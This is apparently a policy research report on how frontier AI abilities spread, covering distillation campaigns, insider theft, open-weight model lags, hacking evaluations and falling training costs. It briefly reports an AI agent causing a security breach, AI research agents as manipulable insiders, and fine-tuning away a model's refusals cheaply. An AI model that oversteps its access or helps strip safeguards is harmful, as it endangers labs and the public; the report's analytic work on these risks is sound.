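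Self-improvement techniques also differ widely in how much infrastructure they need. A good engineer can rebuild agent software from a description. A system that writes thousands of practice tasks, runs them on tens of thousands of chips and discards the tasks that teach bad habits is more like Meta's training run. A rival who learned how such a system was designed would still have to get it running properly.

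### Distillation

A competitor can copy a model's behaviour by training on its answers, which is enough if the competitor only wants the ability. It learns little about the method this way. For example, it couldn't tell from a million of Claude's answers how Anthropic produced the practice tasks that made those answers good.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling its models on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

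Banning accounts did not end the practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the company had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In a June letter described by Lawfare, Anthropic had told US lawmakers about 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The earlier count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the later one about 1.6 million. Either Alibaba sped up over the summer, or Anthropic had at first missed much of the activity.

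These totals are large enough to matter. When DeepSeek released R1, it also taught several smaller models to reason, using about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. The exchanges in Anthropic's February report total twenty times that number. This comparison somewhat overstates how much useful data the distillers collected, because a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges and some of the answers will have been useless. But Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

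Some of the activity spread more than the model's behaviour. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which is one of the main jobs in a self-improvement technique. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and advance its research on model design. This is a problem for a lab that wants to sell its model but keep the speed-up to itself, because a competitor with access can use the model for AI research and gain some of the speed-up without learning anything about the lab's methods.

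Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee in February, according to Just Security. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said that the whole industry uses distillation, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

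The agencies' case against DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, many months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but then the list offers little evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. It's quite plausible that DeepSeek found the reasoning method on its own and used American models for a good deal of its later training data.

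A lab can prevent distillation by not selling the model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. But the NSA, CISA and FBI report that by early September, Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. A lab that does sell its model can check customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this doesn't help much against companies that buy records of other people's conversations, because those conversations come from genuine accounts.

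Only a company that can train a large model benefits from distillation directly, but several of the accused companies release their weights. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the copy, so people who couldn't have distilled the model themselves can get an ability from an open-weight copy.

### Theft by insiders

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese company and founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's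 designs. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and within two weeks he resigned from Google.

A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as finding the evidence too weak for a jury to conclude that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who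 Is Linwei Ding*.

In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

As far as the charges show, Ding took infrastructure designs, not model weights or training methods. Such designs could help with what GPT-3's imitators had lacked. Prosecutors proved that he copied the files and pitched a supercomputer, but they didn't prove that anyone built one. The case is more discouraging about detection and deterrence, because he kept uploading for almost a year, and an engineer with a valuable enough secret might consider a year in prison an acceptable risk.

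### Contractors, hackers and intelligence services

Labs buy much of their training data from outside firms, which employ thousands of temporary workers to write tasks and grade answers. In June 2025 Business Insider found that one such firm, Scale AI, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI online where anyone with the link could open them. Some were marked confidential. Scale restricted public sharing afterwards. Such documents reveal part of a lab's data recipe, because the tasks it pays for show which abilities it is trying to improve.

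Even a careful contractor is a risk if a competitor owns part of it. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale that same month, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to stop using it.

AI Frontiers describes two other incidents, neither of which took a large team. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. OpenAI told its staff, but the public heard about it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

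No government is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's training method. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since skilled spies avoid detection and victims have little reason to disclose a theft. Governments do steal similar things. In March 2024, Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, disclosed that the Russian group Midnight Blizzard had gained access to some of Microsoft's source code.

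This year Anthropic found a group, which it connects with Midnight Blizzard, using Claude throughout its operations. The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and worked out the system's architecture and parts suppliers in several days. The vision system is much simpler than a frontier lab's technology, but the episode suggests that AI also makes stolen material easier to understand.

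### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
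| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. Stopping a crime syndicate calls for SL3, and stopping a routine state operation calls for SL4. No company could easily afford SL5 on its own, and the isolated networks it requires would slow research.

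RAND's levels concern weights, which are harder to steal because they are big. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each. If a lab limits the data leaving the computers that hold such a file to one megabyte a second, a thief needs almost 19 days to copy it out, and the lab has that long to notice. The idea behind the model may fit on a page, so a researcher can remember it and explain it to someone in conversation without setting off an alarm.

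OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he disputes. In Situational Awareness, published later that year, he argued that labs needed top-level security for algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for model weights, because they were already discovering the methods that would produce much more powerful models. He expected these secrets to become as valuable to whoever had them as ten to a hundred times more computing power. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

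He also thought the secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to them, but probably only dozens needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough. As a hypothetical example, if each person who knows a secret has a one percent chance of passing it on in a given year, a leak within the year is practically certain when 1,000 people know it, but the chance falls to 26 percent when only 30 do.

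Aschenbrenner's model was the quantitative trading firm, which keeps its advantage even though an hour's conversation could destroy it. This is a fair point, though such firms do lose secrets when employees leave for competitors. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and the competitor they had joined over a strategy for trading Indian options. The parties settled that December.

Compartments slow research, because researchers who can't discuss their work make fewer connections and repeat each other's mistakes. Aschenbrenner would accept a 10 percent slowdown. In the earlier example of two labs, a technique that doubles the pace of research and stays secret for a year gives a lead equal to 12 months of progress at the old pace. A 10 percent slowdown would reduce the doubled pace to 1.8 times the old one, so the secret would have to last 15 months to give the same lead. Security that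 slows research this much is therefore worthwhile if it makes secrets last at least a quarter longer, which seems likely for implementation details and doubtful for a simple idea that rivals are about to find anyway.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That time has passed, and nobody can say with confidence whether he was right. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Amodei now says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Leaks would explain the smaller lead, but so would rediscovery, open publication and distillation. The public evidence for distillation is much stronger than for stolen methods.

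### AI agents as insiders

Compartments depend on a lab's ability to decide who needs to know what, and AI research agents make that difficult. Sarma and colleagues warn that these agents have an insider's access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. An agent is useful largely because it can search all the code and start experiments by itself, so a lab that restricts it to one project loses much of the benefit. The lab also runs many copies of the same model, so an outsider who finds a way to manipulate one copy can probably manipulate the rest.

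Besides using such an agent to steal, an outsider could use it to subtly influence how the lab's future AI systems develop, as Sarma and colleagues point out. An agent may also cause a breach with no outsider involved, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Agents also weaken the protection that tacit knowledge gives. An engineer who rescues a failing training run may never write down how she did it, but an agent doing the same job leaves a record of what it tried and what failed. Labs keep these records to supervise agents and train better ones, and anyone who copied the records would learn much of what Meta's engineers had to learn from experience.

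Some internal models also hold secrets in their weights. AI Frontiers mentions "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and reserves for its own staff. Someone who stole the weights of a model like that would get a capable coding assistant and some knowledge of how Google works. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's worst case is that someone steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just before it starts to speed up progress dramatically. The thief could start using it for AI research immediately.

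In other respects, agents are safer than employees. No competitor can hire one away, and a lab can record everything it does. If automation let a lab cut the number of people who know a technique from 1,000 to 30, the risk of a leak through conversation would fall sharply, and the lab could focus on protecting computers, which it knows how to do.

A thief would still need data centres to run thousands of copies of a stolen research model and their experiments, so governments and large companies have the most to gain from stealing one.

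## How fast do frontier abilities reach everyone else, and would self-improvement change that?

Anyone who can't steal or build a frontier model can wait for a company to give away a similar one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Between January 2023 and October 2025 the average was three months.

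### What the four months measure

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time between those two dates.

The test is generous to open models. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. They counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in as few as 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

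Kimi K2.6, for example, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November), so on scores alone it was at least five months behind at release. But the margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap a lot, so the two might well count as level under the generous test.

The gap in points also suggests that the four-month estimate is too low. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

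Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from the testing, because people with private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

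Epoch also can't score a model that has few public results, and labs sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. When they do, the measured lag is shorter than the actual lag behind the best existing model.

### The lag in hacking ability

An average over many benchmarks could hide a longer or shorter lag in the abilities that matter most for misuse. In July, AISI measured the lag in cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

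In the first of AISI's two kinds of test, a model had five attempts at each of 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. They also lack active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did no special tuning to get the most out of the open models,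 so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI warns that the gap of four to seven months may not last. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. The open models it tested had only caught up with models from before those jumps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, gave an early indication of how open models would compare with the newer generation. AISI tested it jointly with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. In a separate test of writing attacks on a web browser,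 the best closed models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

These results make the gap look wider than "a few months" suggests. An open model can match a closed one on most tasks and still fail at the hardest, which may be the ones an attacker needs. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A criminal who subscribes to a closed model gets a version that refuses many requests, so the gap is smaller for him.

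CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, its successor GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, according to the summaries in Epoch's *Open-weight models*. This isn't evidence that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

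| Measured by | What lags behind what | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
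| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer's graphics card behind the frontier | A year or less |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on other organisations' data, put the lag in general ability at four to eight months in late 2025. Most of these estimates fall in that range, which is good agreement for such different methods. But they are all averages over a short and unusual period, throughout which several companies were willing to give away models that had cost them many millions of dollars.

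### How much cheaper training gets

If nobody gives a model away, an outsider has to train one. The faster the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls, the sooner a small group could afford it. Researchers' estimates of the yearly efficiency gain from better algorithms range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

The low figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a language model of a given quality halves about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year (cited in Kembery, 2024, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*). Their 95 percent range for the halving time is 5.3 to 13 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of 1.9 to 4.8 times. Estimates based on models' scores on many benchmarks are higher, at about 6 times a year. In late 2025 Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked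 at how quickly developers with less computing power catch up to a score already reached by someone else. His analysis, which he described as quick and possibly mistaken, gave 16 to 60 times a year.

These estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text after pretraining, which leaves out the reinforcement learning that has produced much of the recent progress. Benchmark scores reflect those gains, but also any gains from training for the benchmark itself. Scher's figure includes the advantages of coming second. A follower already knows that the goal is reachable, has often read or guessed how to reach it, and can train on the outputs of a better model, which the leader had no way to do.

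The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on which models are compared, as two examples from the table behind Epoch AI's May result show. DeepSeek's V3 model scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, 21 months later. That implies a gain of at least 2.8 times a year. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the training compute, only three months later. If that rate were steady, the compute needed for training would fall by a factor of several thousand every year. A better explanation is that DeepSeek was already using its chips more efficiently than Anthropic, so some of what looks like fast catching up is a difference between companies that existed all along.

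Even so, a catching-up rate near the top of Scher's range fits the lags. Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. If a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power matches the leader seven months later, the computing power it needs for the same abilities must be falling by a factor of about 50 a year. At the rate of 3 times a year, it would take more than two years to catch up.

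### Cheaper training helps the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of a new way to save computing power. More groups can afford a model of a given ability, which the paper calls the access effect. Every group also gets a better model for the money it already spends, which it calls the performance effect.

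*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, stresses that falling training costs help large investors keep their leads. In their example, the biggest spender is the first to reach a new ability as training gets cheaper. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, but by then the biggest spender has used the same savings to move well beyond it.

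Who gets a new ability first matters for misuse because the leading lab, and anyone it chooses to warn, can find out what the ability does before most others have it. But the lab's progress doesn't stop others from getting that ability later, and a model good enough to help with a crime stays good enough after someone else builds a better one.

### How long would a small group have to wait?

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and a group can spend $1 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 1,000 before the group can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the group must wait ln(1000) ÷ ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table also gives the wait for a company that can spend $100 million.

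| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Company with $100 million | Group with $1 million | Same group, if it learns only half the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

In the last column, labs keep half of the gains secret in logarithmic terms. At a true rate of 6 times a year, the group's costs then fall by a factor of about 2.4 a year (the square root of 6), and its wait doubles. That adds nearly four years, which is a long delay and the most that secrecy about methods can achieve in this example. The example also shows the performance effect. After 3.9 years at the 6-times rate, a leader still spending $1 billion gets a thousand times as much for its money as it does today, so the group is as far behind as ever.

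Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait. Pilz and colleagues include both falling hardware prices and better algorithms in their definition of compute efficiency. Kembery quotes a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of a given ability could fall a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, about fourfold a year, the group in this example would get its model in five years.

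The wait would be longer because the $1 million also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts. Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If a group had to spend four times as much on experiments as on the final run, the cost would have to fall by a further factor of five, which would take another eleven months at the 6-times rate.

There may also be a limit to how small a capable model can get. When DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep the same broad abilities. A thousandfold fall in cost can come partly from better training and hardware rather than from smaller models, but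 nobody has shown that costs can keep falling indefinitely for every ability.

All these waits assume that the group trains the model itself. If the company with $100 million reaches the ability first and publishes the weights, the group can download them that day. It then waits only as long as the company lags behind the frontier, which in practice has been four to eight months, and having only $1 million hardly matters. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The largest open models need far more hardware than a home computer has, but a group can rent it. Someone who wants to run a model at home, where no hosting company can see the requests, has had to wait up to a year for a small enough model of similar ability.

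A single release therefore undoes several years of delay that secrecy about methods might have caused. The short lags depend on a handful of companies continuing to publish their models, and those companies could stop. In April Ho thought Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and wrote that Meta seemed to be backing away from open ones, but Meta published a large model in October. If all of them stopped, the newest abilities would become much harder to get, although every model they had already released would stay available.

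### Why self-improvement might widen the gap

In his essay, Ho considers three ways for a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power to keep up: inventing better methods than the leader, copying the leader's methods, or training on the leader's outputs. He doubts that even all three together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Recursive self-improvement could make each one harder.

Inventing new techniques takes experiments, which require chips, but today a small lab with excellent researchers can sometimes beat a big one to an idea. If AI systems did most of the research, the size of a lab's research workforce would depend largely on how many copies of its best model it could run. Ho thinks this could widen the gap in ability between the leader and other labs even if the gap in computing power stayed the same, because the leader would run more copies of a better model. In April,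 he described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

The shortage of chips would add to this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A lab that already owns data centres can give its own research priority, while one that rents has to outbid everyone else.

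Copying always takes some time. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Ho, even a lab that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months for a training run. A leader that has doubled its pace makes twice as much progress in that time. The leader can also copy other labs, especially those that publish.

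Training on the leader's outputs is the most effective of the three. Ho guesses it lets a follower match the leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power. But the leader can stop this by keeping its best models to itself, which it has more reason to do if those models speed up its research.

### Techniques that only pay off at large scale

Some techniques save much more computing power in a big training run than in a small one. If self-improvement mostly produced techniques like that, a small group could know all the leader's secrets and gain little from them.

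*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help disproportionately at high levels of computing power, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which applies the same distinction, estimates the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Multi-query attention, a later change that makes a finished model cheaper to run, brought no saving in training. In experiments with little computing power, the compute-dependent techniques hardly helped and sometimes made the model worse.

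Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found something similar in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together they explained less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated that other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

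A gain of less than 100 times over eleven years works out to at most 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the group with $1 million would wait more than 16 years, compared with 6.3 years at the usual estimate of 3 times a year. Sixteen years is too long as a forecast, because it leaves out distillation, cheaper chips and everything that labs have learned since 2023. But the slower rate is a strong reason to doubt that a small group's costs fall as fast as the headline figures imply.

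It is harder to say whether techniques found by AI would depend on scale. Gundlach's team found that most of the innovations they tested depended little on scale, though the transformer was an exception. The faster routine that AlphaEvolve found for Google's chips, described earlier, works at any scale, but only for someone who has those chips.

### Would a lack of computing power hold back the leader?

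A leading lab with unlimited AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. The speed of self-improvement and who benefits from it therefore depend on whether a lab can replace experiments with more thinking.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI labs can substitute researchers for computing power. It compares how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on each between 2014 and 2024 as the relative cost of the two changed. In the basic model, labs could substitute one for the other fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow, labs could hardly substitute at all, so extra researchers without extra chips added very little. Rough spending figures from four companies are too little data to show which model is right.

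If the second model is right, a shortage of chips would slow everyone down. The leader would gain less from self-improvement, so a runaway lead would be less likely. But a follower with a tenth of the chips could not make up the difference with clever AI researchers, so the order of the labs would mostly follow their computing power. If the first model is right, the leader could speed up much more. A follower could also do a great deal with a good research AI and modest hardware, if someone gave it access to that AI.

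### Why self-improvement might narrow the gap

A leading lab's research can make progress easier for the developers behind it. Kembery calls this a "slipstream effect", after the way a cyclist rides more easily behind another. If frontier models automate AI research and find ways to train with less computing power, bigger frontier models lead to dangerous abilities in smaller ones. This depends on other developers getting those methods, but they can find many of them by running their own searches like AlphaEvolve's.

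Followers can also do research with public models, as Alibaba did with Claude, and increasingly with open-weight ones, which no lab can withdraw. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the excitement about it. By August 2026, they judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. Much of AI research is coding, so those models can probably also do a good part of the work that sped up Anthropic's research some months earlier.

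A lack of chips hasn't kept every follower far behind so far. Despite American export controls, DeepSeek completed the final training run of its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI. At two or three dollars an hour, that is between $5.6 million and $8.4 million. The figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of the data centre, so not everyone with $8 million could have done the same.

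A more general argument for convergence is that each additional dollar spent on computing power for training brings a smaller improvement, so models trained with modest resources approach the best ones in the long run. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarises research on these "meek" models. The brief concludes that advanced AI will become widely available at fairly low cost, which is a problem for safety policies that rely on restricting access to large amounts of computing.

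Gundlach also worked on this research, and the two results are compatible, since small developers may gain less from each new technique while big developers also gain less from each new dollar. The weak point of the argument for convergence is its measure of performance, because two models that predict text about equally well can differ greatly in what tasks they can complete. Kimi K3 got through more than half the steps of the simulated attack but completed it far less often than the best closed models. Diminishing returns would also matter less if self-improvement kept supplying the leader with new techniques as well as bigger training runs.

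### What would tell the two answers apart

People most often quote the lag in months, but that figure could be badly misleading under self-improvement. Suppose the leader gains 14 index points a year and the best open-weight model is 8 points behind, as in Epoch's data, and the leader then finds a technique that doubles its pace. The table shows where they would stand one year later, depending on when the developers of open models get the same speed-up.

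| Who speeds up | Open model's gain over the year | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 points | 8 | 7 |
| Only the leader | 14 points | 22 | 9 |
| The leader, and followers six months later | 21 points | 15 | 6 |
| Everyone at once | 28 points | 8 | 3 |

In the third row, the lag is slightly shorter than before, although the gap in ability has almost doubled. Someone who looked only at the lag would wrongly conclude that open models were catching up. Epoch publishes both numbers. An ability gap well above the present range of 7 to 11 points would be good evidence that self-improvement favours the leader, especially if it also appeared on private benchmarks.

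The second column matters more to someone worried about a particular crime. If that crime requires a model 14 points better than today's best open one, the public gets such a model in a year with no speed-up, in nine months if followers speed up six months after the leader, and in six months if everyone speeds up at once. So the gap can widen even as the danger arrives sooner. Defenders who can use the leader's model would then have a bigger advantage over attackers, but less time before the attackers got the ability they needed. The public would still wait the full year only if the speed-up stayed entirely inside the leading lab.

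The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either answer. Epoch's estimate of the lag for general ability rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking fell. METR estimated a greater recent acceleration for Anthropic's models alone than for all developers' models together. That would fit with the leader keeping part of a speed-up to itself, but both of METR's figures are too uncertain to prove it.

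Two studies could provide better evidence. A lab or an independent evaluator could test AI-discovered techniques at several budgets, as Gundlach's team did with older ones. If the savings disappeared in small training runs, publishing the techniques would mostly help other large companies. Someone could also repeat METR's measurement at a company that uses only open-weight models for its research. If that company had sped up nearly as much as Anthropic, the speed-up would be available to anyone with those models, and keeping the methods secret would not stop it from spreading.

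It would also help to know how long labs use their best models before anyone else can. Labs could publish the date they first used each model internally, which would reveal nothing about how they built it. If they kept models to themselves for two months one year and eight months the next, the real lag would grow by six months even if Epoch's figure stayed the same.

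## What could terrorist or criminal groups do with them?

Criminals already use AI to break into companies, and they don't need a lab's secret research methods to do it. They subscribe to a commercial model, steal someone else's access, or download an open-weight model. A self-improvement technique affects them mainly by producing better models, which it does even if the lab keeps it secret.

The table lists the ways a group could use advanced AI, starting with the least demanding. The costs are rough estimates.

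| Route | Money | Hardware | Skill | Does the lab's secret technique matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a commercial service | Nothing to a few hundred dollars a month | A laptop | Directing the model and disguising the purpose | Indirectly, because it makes the model better |
| Download an open-weight model | Free to download, about $50 an hour to run one of the largest | Rented GPUs | Running a server | Indirectly, once open models have caught up |
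| Adapt an open-weight model | A few hundred dollars to weaken its refusals, hundreds of thousands to add a major ability | One GPU to several hundred | Machine-learning engineering | Partly, because a better training recipe would help |
| Steal a lab's weights | $1 million or more | As for the largest open-weight models | Professional hacking, or a helper inside the lab | Indirectly, because the weights already contain its benefits |
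| Run a self-improvement loop | About $50,000 for a narrow search, many millions for a competitive model | Dozens to many thousands of GPUs | A research team | Directly |

### What each route costs

A subscription to a leading commercial model costs between $20 and a few hundred dollars a month. Some criminals pay nothing because they steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model. The customer pays the bill, and the activity appears under the customer's name. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

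A company's safeguards make this route harder, but a user refused by one company can try another. Anthropic found a platform built for researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI released the weights under a custom licence that lets other people run the model on their own hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, about ten times the memory of a high-end GPU. In practice a user would rent two servers with eight GPUs each, which at $3 per GPU-hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. A group could also pay a hosting company for each request, which costs much less but may let the company see what the group is doing.

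Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using one GPU and less than $200. Adding a major new ability costs more. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training its V3 model to become the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000 in computing, on top of the millions it had spent on V3.

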